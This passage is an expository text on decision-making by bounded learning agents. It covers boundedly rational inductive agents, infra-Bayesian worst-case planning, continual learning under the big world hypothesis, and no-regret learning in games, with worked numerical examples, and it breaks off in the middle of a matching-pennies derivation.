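Oesterheld and colleagues point out that maximising expected utility with a logical inductor's prices as probabilities does not work, for a reason Garrabrant identified in 2017. To choose between a €5 note and a €10 note, an agent needs to know what it would get from each. It can read this from the prices of bets conditional on its action, but the market cancels such a bet if the agent does something else. If one trader owns most of the wealth in the market and bets heavily that taking the €10 would pay nothing, the agent relies on the resulting price and takes the €5. The market then cancels the bet and returns the trader's money, so the trader can make the same bet every day and keep the price wrong.

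The agent could sometimes pick an action at random, so that false bets lose money. But a random action may be disastrous, and it shows only what happens when the agent acts at random. If others are predicting the agent, the same action may have different results when the agent chooses it deliberately. A logical inductor also cannot concentrate on the sentences that matter for a decision.

### Recommendations with promises

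Oesterheld and colleagues start from choices instead of beliefs, and they never assign a payoff to an option the agent didn't take. In each round $t$, the agent picks an option from a finite set, states an estimate $e_t$ of its reward and receives the reward $r_t$, which is between 0 and 1. The agent also has a set of hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a rule that gives an option, called its recommendation, and a number $h_t$ between 0 and 1, called its promise, in every round. The promise is a forecast of the reward for following the recommendation. The hypotheses don't have to describe the environment, and the set might contain every program that runs within a certain time.

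The first requirement is that the agent doesn't overestimate its rewards on average in the long run:

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t - r_t) \le 0$$

The other requirement, called coverage, concerns hypotheses that promise more than the agent's own estimate. In a round where $h_t > e_t$, the agent counts as rejecting the hypothesis. It may do this in finitely many rounds without a reason, but if it goes on forever it needs evidence. The evidence comes from a test set $M$, a set of rounds in which the agent took the recommended option. The hypothesis's record after $T$ rounds is

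$$\ell_T = \sum_{t\in M,\ t\le T} (r_t - h_t)$$

An agent covers a hypothesis if it rejects the hypothesis only finitely often, or if the hypothesis's record in the rounds where the agent rejects it falls without limit. A boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, doesn't overestimate its rewards and covers every hypothesis in its set.

If an agent compares rules only by their average rewards, without promises, the result depends on when it tests each rule. Suppose the agent chooses between 0.2 and 0.4 on odd days and between 0.6 and 0.9 on even days, and receives the number it picks. One rule always takes the larger number. A second rule takes the smallest number above 0.5 if there is one, and otherwise the largest number. If the agent tests the first rule only on odd days and the second only on even days, the first averages 0.4 and the second 0.6, even though the first is the better rule.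 Promises remove this problem. The first rule can promise 0.4 on odd days and 0.9 on even days, and since its record never falls below zero, the agent can't keep rejecting it on the days when it promises 0.9.

### The bet on $\pi$, one condition at a time

In the repeated version of the bet, the agent chooses in round $t$ between the value of the $2^t$-th binary digit of $\pi$ and a sure payment $x_t$. Suppose the sure payment alternates between 0.6 and 0.3. An agent that can't predict the digits should take the sure payment when it is 0.6 and bet on the digit when it is 0.3, which earns 0.55 per round on average. Always taking the sure payment averages 0.45, and always betting on the digit averages 0.5.

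An agent that only has to avoid overestimation can do almost anything. For example, it could always bet on the digit while its estimates alternate between 0 and 1.

If we add the hypothesis that recommends the sure payment and promises exactly $x_t$, its record is always zero. Because that record never falls, the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often, so from some round on its estimate must be at least $x_t$. Because the agent doesn't overestimate, it must earn at least 0.45 on average, though it could still do this by always taking the sure payment.

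The agent's set can also include a hypothesis that recommends the digit and promises slightly less than half, say 0.49. As long as the agent can't choose its tests according to what the digits are, each test improves the record by 0.01 on average, so the record eventually rises without limit. The agent again has to stop rejecting the hypothesis, and its estimate must be at least 0.49. The promise needs to be below 0.5 because at exactly 0.5 the record would follow a random walk, and the agent could reject the hypothesis only at the low points. But if the set also includes hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, the agent's estimate can't stay below 0.5 by any fixed amount.

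Together, these conditions raise the estimate to the larger of $x_t$ and 0.5 in the limit, so the agent in the example must earn an average of 0.55. Since it can't predict the digits, it can do this only if, in all but a vanishing share of rounds, it takes a sure payment of 0.6 and bets on the digit when the sure payment is 0.3. The derivation uses the agent's inability to predict the digit, not a probability for the digit.

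### Repeated adversarial offers

The adversarial offer gives an agent a choice between $a_0$, a sure payment of 0.5, and $a_1$, which pays only if the agent refuses it. An agent that knew the value of both options would contradict itself, but a BRIA never needs the value of the option it didn't take. It gets 0.5 whenever it takes $a_0$ and 0 whenever it takes $a_1$.

One hypothesis recommends $a_0$ and promises 0.5. Its record is always zero, so the agent's estimate has to be at least 0.5 from some round on. To earn that much on average, the agent must take $a_0$ in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

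Another hypothesis recommends $a_1$ and promises 1. The agent can't dismiss this hypothesis by argument. If it keeps rejecting the hypothesis, it has to test it infinitely often. Each test lowers the record by 1, and the agent loses 0.5. But the tests can be rare. If the agent runs them in rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on, it runs seven tests by round 1,000,000 and loses 3.5 in total. Its average loss per round tends to zero.

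A program that could commit to randomising might do better here, but the BRIA criterion doesn't require it to. Oesterheld and colleagues don't want a standard of rationality to depend on whether an agent has access to random numbers that others can't predict. They also reject low regret, the usual standard for learning in such problems, which requires an agent to earn nearly as much as the best rule it could have followed. In one of their examples, an agent takes option A with probability $p$, where A pays $\frac14 + \frac{p}{2}$ and option B pays $\frac{p}{4}$ more than A. Always taking A earns 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, because B would have paid 1. Always taking B earns 0.25 and has no regret.

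A BRIA that doesn't randomise learns to take A, because A then gives a reward of 0.75 every time. Some philosophers would take B in such cases, because its reward is at least as high as A's whatever $p$ is. Others would take A, because agents that take A end up with more. The BRIA criterion favours A because it evaluates an action only by what happens when the agent takes it.

### An auction among hypotheses

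A standard that no program could meet would have the same problem as requiring omniscience. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore describe an algorithm that produces a BRIA by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has an account that starts at zero, and it bids the reward it promises or its whole balance, whichever is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward the agent earns.

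Every hypothesis also receives an allowance in each round, for instance $\frac{1}{n\,i^2}$ for hypothesis $i$ in round $n$. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time, but the total allowance per round across all hypotheses shrinks to zero.

- The agent doesn't overestimate, because no hypothesis can spend more than its allowance and its earnings. All overestimates together can't exceed the total allowance, which comes to about 24 over the first million rounds, or 0.00002 per round.
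- The agent covers every hypothesis. One that never won would eventually save enough to bid its full promise, and the agent could no longer reject it. If the agent keeps rejecting a hypothesis, that hypothesis must keep losing its growing allowance in rounds that it won, which means that its record falls without limit.

The algorithm can add hypotheses to the auction one at a time, so it runs only finitely many at any step. It needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses do, because a hypothesis that could compute the agent's choice could always recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would keep rejecting that hypothesis without ever following its recommendation. But the agent doesn't have to be more powerful than its environment, which may include faster machines or a copy of the agent itself.

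### What such an agent earns

The reasoning about $\pi$ and the adversarial offer generalizes to two theorems. The first applies when some option in each round guarantees a payoff of at least $L_t$ and an efficient program can identify both the option and the guarantee. If a BRIA covers all efficiently computable hypotheses, its long-run average payoff is then at least the average of $L_t$. For example, if the BRIA can always refuse a bet and keep what it has, a trader can't take a fixed amount from it round after round.

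The other theorem covers options whose payoffs look random. A sequence of payoffs counts as random with mean $\mu$ if no method within a given time limit can select a series of rounds in which the average differs from $\mu$. A BRIA that could take such an option in every round earns at least $\mu$ on average. The time limit must be long enough to cover the agent's own computations. Otherwise, an agent that could predict the digits of $\pi$ could test the bet on the digit only when the digit was 0, and the results would not show how the bet does on average.

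Similarly, when the options are genuinely random lotteries whose expected payoffs an efficient program can compute, a BRIA learns to choose the one with the highest expected payoff. In these cases the agent comes to behave as expected utility theory prescribes, although the criterion is stated without utilities or probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger criterion could also give the agent the consistent beliefs of a logical inductor. They conjecture that a logical inductor with some randomisation could be a component of a BRIA.

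### Two such agents in a game

When two BRIAs play the same game in every round, each is part of the other's environment. Suppose the game is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player earns 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 1 and the other player earns 0. A player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, and defecting guarantees it at least 0.2.

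Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem, the traditional name for a result showing that a wide range of outcomes is possible. For any pattern of play that gives both players more than they can guarantee themselves with a single fixed action, some pair of BRIAs will converge to that pattern or to one as close to it as we like. Conversely, any two BRIAs whose hypothesis sets include a few very simple hypotheses will each earn at least the guaranteed amount in the long run, which is 0.2 here.

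Permanent or almost permanent cooperation is therefore possible. In the proof, both agents always estimate a payoff between 0.2 and 0.6, say 0.4. They cooperate in, for instance, 95% of rounds, so they don't overestimate. They choose the other rounds at random so that no hypothesis can predict them. In these rounds, one agent tests hypotheses that promise more than 0.4 while the other defects. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 1 then gets only 0.2, so its record falls by 0.8. Every rival hypothesis fails in the same way, and the agents go on cooperating.

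Cooperation lasts here because the agent never observes what would happen if it defected while the other cooperated. In the folk theorems for repeated games, players cooperate because they fear later punishment. That fear can't explain cooperation here, because under the BRIA criterion only the current round's reward counts. One could object that the agent gives up 0.4 in every cooperative round. A possible reply is that an opponent who reasons the same way might defect too, but in this proof the tests coincide with the opponent's defection only because the agents coordinate their random numbers.

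The theorem therefore shows that agents meeting the criterion can cooperate, but doesn't show that separately designed agents would. The criterion also allows a pair to cooperate in only 1% of rounds and defect in the rest, for an average of 0.204 each. To predict which outcome a pair will reach, we would need to know how the agents run their tests.

### The price of a guarantee in the limit

A BRIA can take a very long time to learn. Suppose hypothesis number 1 recommends an option that always yields 0.5, and promises that amount, while hypothesis number 100 recommends an option that always yields 0.9. Number 100 can't win the auction until its balance reaches 0.5. With the allowance above, that takes more than $10^{2000}$ rounds. If the designer replaces $\frac1n$ in the allowance with $\frac{1}{\sqrt n}$, it takes about six million rounds, but the limit on overestimation in the first million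 rounds rises from 0.00002 to about 0.003 per round. Both versions are BRIAs, so the criterion gives no basis for choosing between them.

The theory as it stands requires short-sighted choice. For example, a machine might earn 0.5 a day if the agent maintains it. Skipping maintenance earns 0.1 more that day but lowers the machine's basic earnings by 1% from then on. Since skipping guarantees the higher payoff that day, a BRIA has to learn to skip almost every day. The basic earnings shrink towards zero, and the agent is left with 0.1 a day instead of 0.5. A designer could treat a whole year as one decision, with the year's earnings as the reward, but the agent would then need many years to learn anything.

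Exploration can also do more harm than the theory allows for. In the theory, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and there is always another round, so no single test can do lasting damage to the averages. A real agent could break something it can't replace. If a hypothesis recommends a dangerous action and keeps promising a high reward, the agent has to try the action repeatedly or raise its estimate to match the promise. The designer can leave such hypotheses out of the set, but must then judge in advance which ones are dangerous.

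Finally, the criterion doesn't constrain any single decision. However we change a BRIA's choices and estimates in the first million rounds, it's still a BRIA if its later behaviour stays the same. An agent that faces the bet on the $10^{100}$-th digit once, and never faces a similar bet, could therefore take either option. Bounded optimality does rank programs for a machine that will run for a limited time, but it leaves the choice of program to a designer. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the designer may face the same paradoxes as the agent, for instance when others can predict which program the designer will choose.

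## What should an agent do when the world is too large for it to model?

An agent that is smaller than its world can't count on having the true environment among its hypotheses, but it may still know something true about that environment. In infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, the agent relies on what it knows and plans for the worst in everything else. Researchers on continual learning instead recommend that the agent keep adjusting its current answer rather than look for a final one.

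### A pattern in half of the bits

In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy illustrates the problem with an endless sequence of bits. Every even bit is 0, while the odd bits can be anything, including a sequence that no computer could generate. A person would soon notice the pattern in the even bits and ignore the odd ones, but a Bayesian agent has to account for both, because each of its hypotheses is a probability distribution over whole sequences.

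A hypothesis's errors on the odd bits can then outweigh its accuracy on the even bits. Suppose the even bits are 0 only 90% of the time, and the agent has two hypotheses. Hypothesis A has this frequency right but treats the odd bits as coin tosses. Hypothesis B predicts every odd bit correctly but treats the even bits as coin tosses. A gives a typical pair of bits a probability of about 0.36, and B gives it 0.5. After 100 pairs, the evidence favours B by a factor of more than $10^{14}$, so the agent predicts the even bits no better than chance.

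An agent with enough hypotheses can avoid this. Solomonoff induction, the prediction method inside AIXI, considers everything that a program could generate. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that it learns any computable pattern in part of a sequence if its probabilities for 0 and 1 are rescaled to add up to 1. But *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) shows that it may never finish learning. The error on each bit is the probability that the predictor gives to the wrong value. If a program of $k$ bits generates the whole sequence, the errors add up to at most about $k \ln 2$, or 69 for a program of 100 bits. If only the even bits follow a pattern, the error on them still tends to zero, but the sum of those errors can be infinite. The predictor then becomes nearly sure of each next even bit, yet gives zero probability to the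 pattern holding forever. Such sequences are rare, because no computable random process has a positive chance of producing one. If the predictor takes the odd bits as given instead of trying to predict them, the sum is always finite.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) gets a finite total in another way, by letting a hypothesis use the predictor's own forecasts for any bits the hypothesis doesn't cover. This requires a reflective oracle, an idealised device that no ordinary computer can provide, to answer questions about programs that may consult the same device.

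### Beliefs as sets of distributions

Infra-Bayesianism lets a hypothesis make no prediction about the odd bits. It represents the hypothesis that every even bit is 0 as the set of all probability distributions that give this pattern a probability of 1, whatever they predict for the odd bits. The set is convex, meaning any mixture of two members is also a member. For a single coin, a convex set is an interval, such as all probabilities of heads between 0.3 and 0.45. Several of these hypotheses can be true at once, and no odd bit can be evidence against the one about the even bits.

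The members of a set $\Psi$ usually disagree about the expected value of a payoff $f$, so the agent uses the lowest:

$$\mathbb{E}_\Psi[f] = \min_{\mu \in \Psi} \mathbb{E}_\mu[f]$$

It also has a prior over hypotheses, as a Bayesian does. To value a plan, it finds the worst case under each hypothesis and averages the results, weighted by the prior. It then picks the plan with the highest value.

The shop's Bayesian pricing program considered only the demand curves $100-5p$ and $120-5p$, and kept switching between them when the true curve was $110-5p$. An infra-Bayesian program could replace the two curves with one hypothesis, that expected demand each day lies somewhere between them. This is true, so the program has no reason to abandon it. The worst case is the lower curve, so the program charges €12, which guarantees an expected profit of €320 a day. Under the true curve it earns €400,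 €5 less than at the best price, and so does the Bayesian program. But if demand can move around within the range, the Bayesian program may earn only €300 on a day when it charges €14, while the infra-Bayesian program's expected profit is still at least €320.

### How fast can such an agent learn?

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study an agent that has to find out which of its hypotheses are true while it acts. Measuring regret against the best rule the agent could have followed can be hopeless in a world that may react to everything it does, because in some problems the unavoidable regret grows exponentially with the number of steps in an episode. They therefore compare the agent with the best guarantee. Let $f^M(a)$ be the lowest expected reward for action $a$ that hypothesis $M$ allows. The regret over $T$ rounds is

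$$\max_{\theta}\Big( T \max_a f^M(a) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]\Big)$$

where $\theta$ covers every environment consistent with $M$, including those that change over time and work against the agent. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, describes the same situation as a game, in which the agent picks an action and an adversary then picks one of the distributions that the hypothesis allows.

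One of Appel and Kosoy's bounds concerns Markov decision processes in which each action leads to a set of distributions over the next state and reward, instead of a single distribution. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each, they prove that some algorithm has a regret of order

$$H\sqrt{S^3 A\,T}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Rewards are scaled so that the best guarantee for a whole episode is at most 1. Since regret grows only with the square root of $T$, the average regret per episode shrinks to zero, but it can do so slowly. With 10 states, 5 actions and 20 steps, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound falls to 0.1 per episode after 200 million episodes. The best earlier bound grew with $T^{2/3}$.

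The algorithm makes its predictions by running a betting market, much like a logical inductor. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions fall outside the hypothesis's set. Another bettor profits if the market overestimates rewards. The market sets its odds so that total wealth stays the same whatever happens, so no bettor can keep winning forever. The predictions must therefore end up close to every true hypothesis and can't stay too optimistic. However, the algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and whether a polynomial-time algorithm could match its bound on long runs is an open question. The bound limits how much experience the agent needs, but an agent too small to model its world may also be too slow to run the algorithm.

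### Sticking to a plan

Planning for the worst case makes it harder to update on observations. An example from Diffractor and Vanessa's *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor is Appel's pen name) shows why. An agent sees a fair coin land and says "heads" or "tails". It may be in either of two environments, and it has no probabilities for them:

| Environment | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
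|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 for saying "heads", 0 for "tails" | 1 for saying "tails", 0 for "heads" |
| Reverse heads | 0 for saying "heads", 1 for "tails" | 0.5 for either answer |

An agent that always says "tails" expects 0.5 in Copy and 0.75 in Reverse heads, so it expects at least 0.5 either way. An agent that names the side it sees expects 1 in Copy but only 0.25 in Reverse heads, so the best plan is to say "tails" every time.

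Now the coin lands heads. If the agent considers only what can still happen, either answer might earn it 0, so it has no reason to follow its plan. To keep to the plan, it has to remember how much it expected to earn from the coin landing tails, which was 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse heads. When it adds these amounts, "heads" guarantees 0.25 and "tails" guarantees 0.5. Infra-Bayesian beliefs in their full form therefore include such amounts as well as probabilities.

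The theory also covers some cases in which something in the world predicts the agent's choice. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can take a closed box alone or together with a second box that contains $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expects the agent to take both. The agent can't model a predictor that models the agent, so it has to allow for any prediction. An ordinary worst-case planner would take both boxes, because this guarantees $1,000. Kosoy adds the assumption that the agent gets an infinite reward if the prediction turns out false. Experience never contradicts this assumption, since the predictor is never wrong. A false prediction then can't be the worst case, so the agent plans for a correct one and takes only the closed box, expecting $1,000,000.

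A later version replaces the infinite reward with an empty set of distributions, which marks the false prediction as impossible. Neither version works if the payoff depends on what the agent would do in a situation that never arises. For example, suppose the boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the first one only if it predicts that the agent, seeing it full, would leave the $1,000. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take the $1,000, it leaves the first box empty. The agent then never sees that box full, so its behavior can't prove the prediction false.

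### Is this too pessimistic?

An agent that always plans for the worst can still do useful things, even though almost anything could go wrong, because it assumes the worst only within each hypothesis and can have many hypotheses. Suppose the pricing program has another hypothesis, that expected demand never falls below $109-5p$. If this is true, the program can guarantee itself about €396 a day by charging €12.90. Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low regret will earn, on average, at least about as much as the best guarantee that any true hypothesis offers. It can therefore take advantage of a favorable world if one of its hypotheses captures what makes that world favorable.

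*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) examines what happens if none does. In a version of its main example with simple numbers, an agent knows that touching a hot stove gives it a loss of 1 and a bad day gives it a loss of 3, but not which days will be bad. It also has a habit of touching the stove every day for as long as good and bad days alternate. An adversary in control of the days could exploit this habit by alternating them, which would give the agent an average daily loss of 2.5 (1.5 from the bad days and 1 from the stove). But the adversary could do more harm by making every day bad, for a daily loss of 3. The habit therefore doesn't weaken the agent's worst-case guarantee, and an agent with low regret may have it. If good and bad days do alternate, such an agent will touch the stove every day.

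A Bayesian agent with low regret can have similar flaws. The advantage of the infra-Bayesian agent is that a rough hypothesis is often enough to rule a flaw out. Suppose a more complicated pattern triggers the habit: a day is bad unless its number is divisible by 4, 9, 25 or the square of some other prime. About 61% of days are then bad. The agent needs only the hypothesis that days divisible by 4 or 9 are good. Under this hypothesis, an adversary can make at most 67% of days bad, for a loss of 2 a day. But an adversary that follows the full pattern could trigger the habit, and the agent would then lose 1.82 + 1 = 2.82 a day. Because this is more than 2, the habit causes high regret, so an agent with low regret can't have it.

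This still requires hypotheses that account for most of the good things that happen. One suggestion is to add hypotheses that limit the agent's average bad luck. The essay argues that this fails, because longer and longer runs of bad days can break any limit over a fixed period, and testing a limit over the agent's whole life would use up much of that life. It concludes that infra-Bayesian guarantees for general environments are weak so far, though better than the classical ones. The reply to the charge of pessimism therefore depends on how good the agent's hypotheses are.

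### Learning without a final answer

An infra-Bayesian agent still looks for hypotheses that stay true. Abel and colleagues question whether learning should aim for something permanent. They would treat learning as adaptation rather than a search for a solution, so that an agent keeps improving and may never solve its task. They admit that this leaves basic questions open, such as how to measure progress without an optimum to compare it with, and whether regret is still a useful standard.

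In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Abel and five other researchers made the idea precise. They start from a set $B$ of basic policies, which might be all the policies that a neural network of a certain size can represent. A learning agent moves around in this set as it gains experience. An agent $\lambda$ has settled if, after some history $h$, it acts like a single basic policy $b$ whatever happens next:

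$$\lambda(hh') = b(hh') \quad \text{for every continuation } h'$$

A problem is one of continual reinforcement learning if the agents that perform best on it never settle.

Whether a problem counts therefore depends on $B$ as well as on the environment. If $B$ contains every function from histories to actions, every learning program is already in $B$ and has settled on a basic policy before it starts. The definition is informative only if the basic policies are simpler than the agents that search among them.

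### Tracking a quantity that changes

The big world hypothesis, which Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed in 2024, offers a reason why the best agent should never settle on a fixed solution. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as the idea that the world is bigger than the agent. An agent in such a world may lack the capacity to learn the best fixed solution, so it should keep updating an approximate one, which researchers call tracking. This can apply even if the laws of the world never change. Demand in the shop, for example, may depend in a fixed way on the weather, school holidays and the prices of fifty rivals, but to a program with no room for these variables, demand will seem to drift and jump.

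Suppose an agent wants to estimate a quantity from a series of observations. After each observation $x$, it moves its estimate $m$ part of the way towards $x$:

$$m \leftarrow m + \alpha\,(x - m)$$

If the step size $\alpha$ is $1/n$ at the $n$-th observation, $m$ is the average of all observations so far. If the quantity is 0 for 100 observations and then jumps to 1, this running average is only $10/110$, or 0.09, ten observations after the jump. With a constant step size of 0.1, each observation removes a tenth of the remaining error, so the estimate after the same ten observations is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 0.65. The running average needs 187 observations after the jump to reach the same value.

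The constant step size makes the estimate less accurate when nothing changes. Suppose average demand is fixed, and daily sales vary around it with a standard deviation of 10 units. After 1,000 days, the running average is typically off by 0.3 units, and its error keeps shrinking. The estimate with a step size of 0.1 is typically off by 2.3 units no matter how long it runs, because it is only about as accurate as an average of the last 19 days.

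If average demand itself changes by a random amount each day, with a standard deviation of 1 unit, the constant step size works better than the running average. Its typical error is 3.1 units, while the running average is off by about 18 units after 1,000 days and gets steadily worse. The best constant step size for this case is 0.095. A program that uses a constant step size never settles on one estimate, so this is a small example of continual learning.

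That step size is right only if the changes are random. An agent that knows only that average demand moves by at most 1 unit a day could plan for the worst case, as in infra-Bayesianism. The worst case is a steady drift in one direction, because the estimate then lags behind. With a step size of 0.095, the lag is about 9.5 units. To minimize its worst-case error with a constant step size, the agent has to learn faster, using a step size of about 0.28. This cuts the lag to 2.6 units but makes the estimate noisier.

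### An agent inside its world

Researchers who test the big world hypothesis usually limit the agent's resources, such as memory, computing time or energy. Lewandowski and colleagues object that such limits can be arbitrary and hard to enforce, and that they prevent researchers from studying what happens when an agent grows. They prefer to derive the limit from the fact that the agent is part of its environment.

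The environments are universal, meaning they can simulate any algorithm, and local, meaning every small part changes according to the same rule and depends only on its neighbours. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of the eight cells around it. People have built patterns in it that work as general-purpose computers.

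An agent in such a world is a finite group of cells. Some hold its input, some its output and the rest its internal state. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the inputs include everything outside the agent that can affect its next state, the agent is equivalent to a policy acting in a partially observable Markov decision process with infinitely many states. However large the agent is, its internal state is finite, so there are always sequences of behaviour it can't produce.

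They then need a goal for which such an agent should never stop adapting. They call it interactivity, and define it using algorithmic complexity $K$, the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence. If the agent's inputs and outputs so far are its past, and those of the next $T$ steps are its future, then

$$\text{interactivity} = K(\text{future}) - K(\text{future} \mid \text{past})$$

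where the last term is the length of the shortest program that produces the future when given the past. An agent that repeats one action forever scores close to zero, because its future is simple anyway. An agent whose behaviour is random also scores close to zero, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but becomes predictable to anyone who knows the past.

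Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's capacity sets both upper and lower bounds on the highest interactivity it can reach. The upper bound is easiest to see for a deterministic agent that observes only its own actions. If it has simple rules and $n$ bits of internal state, these determine its whole future, so a program of little more than $n$ bits can produce that future. Knowing the past can shorten this program by no more than its full length. A larger agent can reach higher interactivity, up to its own limit.

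They also propose, without proving it, that interactivity measures an agent's ability to keep adapting. This is doubtful under the definition above, because an agent that has memorised 1,000 random bits and repeats them forever scores nearly 1,000 over each cycle, although it has stopped learning.

### What the networks could sustain

Algorithmic complexity is uncomputable, so for their experiments Lewandowski and colleagues replace program length with prediction error. The agent contains a predictor of its own future inputs and outputs. They compare a frozen copy of the predictor with one that keeps learning, and define interactivity as the frozen copy's squared errors minus those of the learning one. Suppose the agent predicts only the next value of the quantity that jumped from 0 to 1. Over the ten observations after the jump, the squared errors add up to 10 for an estimate frozen at 0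 and 4.6 for one that learns with a step size of 0.1, so interactivity is 5.4. Over the next ten observations, with both estimates starting from 0.65, it is only 0.7, because there is less left to learn. To keep its interactivity high, an agent must keep producing behaviour that its predictor can't yet predict but can learn to.

By this measure, the memorised sequence no longer guarantees a high score. If the predictor stops learning, the two sets of errors are equal and the score is zero. If the policy stops changing, the predictor can learn to predict it. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent with this goal is limited by its capacity and that, if it stops learning, it does worse than it could have. But the result about stopping comes largely from the goal, which rewards learning itself, so it doesn't show that an agent with an ordinary goal, such as running a shop at a profit,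 has to learn forever.

In the experiments, the agent observed only its own actions, and its predictor was linear. Its policy was either a deep linear network or a deep ReLU network. Each layer of a deep linear network only multiplies its input by a table of weights, so the network can compute only linear functions, however many layers it has. A ReLU network also sets negative values to zero between layers, which is common in practice and lets the network compute far more complicated functions.

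The ReLU network did worse than the deep linear network, despite being more powerful. Its interactivity collapsed, and its actions had no predictable structure. The deep linear network sustained its interactivity with actions that rose and fell in a slowly changing wave. A fixed linear predictor could predict the wave for a short time, but only one that kept learning could predict it for long. Extra width raised the linear networks' scores slightly and extra depth raised them a lot, although the scores of deeper networks also fluctuated more. Since depth doesn't let a linear network compute anything new, Lewandowski and colleagues attribute the gain from depth to faster change in the function the network computes.

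The collapse fits earlier findings that deep nonlinear networks can lose their ability to learn during long training (loss of plasticity). But a linear predictor may favour a linear policy because it can learn that policy's actions more easily, and an agent that observes only itself doesn't face a large outside world. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent able to sustain a given level of interactivity could also learn any other behaviour that needs no more than that level, including behaviour that earns rewards, but they haven't tested this. A direct test would be to train both kinds of network on a task with ordinary rewards and many hidden variables, and check whether the networks that sustained more interactivity also earned more reward.

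## What happens when learning agents face one another?

A pricing program with a constant step size can track drifting demand as long as the drift doesn't depend on the program's own actions. Once a second shop opens with its own learning program, the first shop's prices also affect how the rival sets its prices, and so affect later demand. If the first shop cuts its price, it wins customers until the rival's program adjusts, so last month's sales reflect how the rival behaved before it adjusted. A Markov decision process assumes that the probabilities of the next state are fixed given the current state and action, and the rival's learning breaks this assumption. Including the rival's memory in the state would make the probabilities fixed again, but the first program can't observe that memory, much of which concerns the first program.

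Economists usually predict the outcome of such contests with a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing only its own. Every finite game has at least one if the players can randomise. But many games have several, and finding even one is among the hardest problems in a class called PPAD, whose problems always have a solution but may have no efficient way to find it. Learning agents often fail to reach an equilibrium, although Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) report in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that the usual defence of the prediction is that players eventually will.

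### Two kinds of regret

Let $u_t(a)$ be what action $a$ would have earned in round $t$, given what the other players did, and let $a_t$ be the action the learner took. External regret compares the learner with the best single action:

$$\max_a \sum_t u_t(a) - \sum_t u_t(a_t)$$

Swap regret compares it with the best rule $\rho$ for replacing each action, wherever it occurred, with another:

$$\max_\rho \sum_t u_t(\rho(a_t)) - \sum_t u_t(a_t)$$

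Efficient algorithms can keep either total from growing faster than the square root of the number of rounds, whatever the opponents do. The average regret per round then shrinks toward zero, and researchers call this no-regret learning.

Suppose two shops compete for one customer a day. Each picks a profit margin in whole euros from 1 to 10, the cheaper shop makes the sale, and a coin toss settles ties. Both pick €3 on 80% of days and €10 on the other 20%, always on the same days, so each earns €2.20 a day on average. The best fixed margin against this rival is €2, which would earn €2 a day, so neither shop has any external regret. But if one shop had picked €9 whenever it picked €10, and €2 whenever it picked €3, it would have earned €3.40 a day, so its swap regret is €1.20 a day.

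The equilibria that go with these measures allow the players' actions to be correlated. They can be described using a mediator who draws a combination of actions at random and privately tells each player its part. The mediator's distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by switching actions after hearing the advice, and a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player gains by committing to one fixed action before hearing it. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues state the standard result that the frequencies of play approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria if every player has vanishing external regret, and the set of correlated equilibria if every player has vanishing swap regret.

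The two shops are in a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated one. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that in any correlated equilibrium of such a market, each firm earns at most the margin of one price step, here €1 a day. High prices are therefore compatible with low external regret but not with low swap regret. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) shows that a coarse correlated equilibrium can even consist entirely of actions that are worse than some alternative whatever the opponents do. Correlated equilibria exclude such actions, but players with the lowest achievable swap regret may still move chaotically from round to round.

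Both measures also hold the rival's moves fixed. The €3.40 figure assumes the rival would have kept charging €3 and €10 while losing every sale.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to play heads half the time.

Suppose both players learn by multiplicative weights, a common no-regret method. Each player gives heads and tails a weight and plays each with probability proportional to its weight. After every round, the player multiplies each action's weight by $e^{u}$, where $u$ is the chance that that action would have won the round. This is the exponential rule from the theory of information costs, applied to running totals of $u$. If the matcher starts at 60% heads and the other player at 50%, the matcher's chance of heads falls to 30% by round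 7, rises to 85% by round 15, falls to 4% by round 23 and rises to 99% by round 34.

To see why, let $x$ and $y$ be the two players' chances of heads, and $a$ and $b$ the logarithms of their odds. The updates are

$$a \leftarrow a + (2y - 1), \qquad b \leftarrow b - (2x - 1)$$

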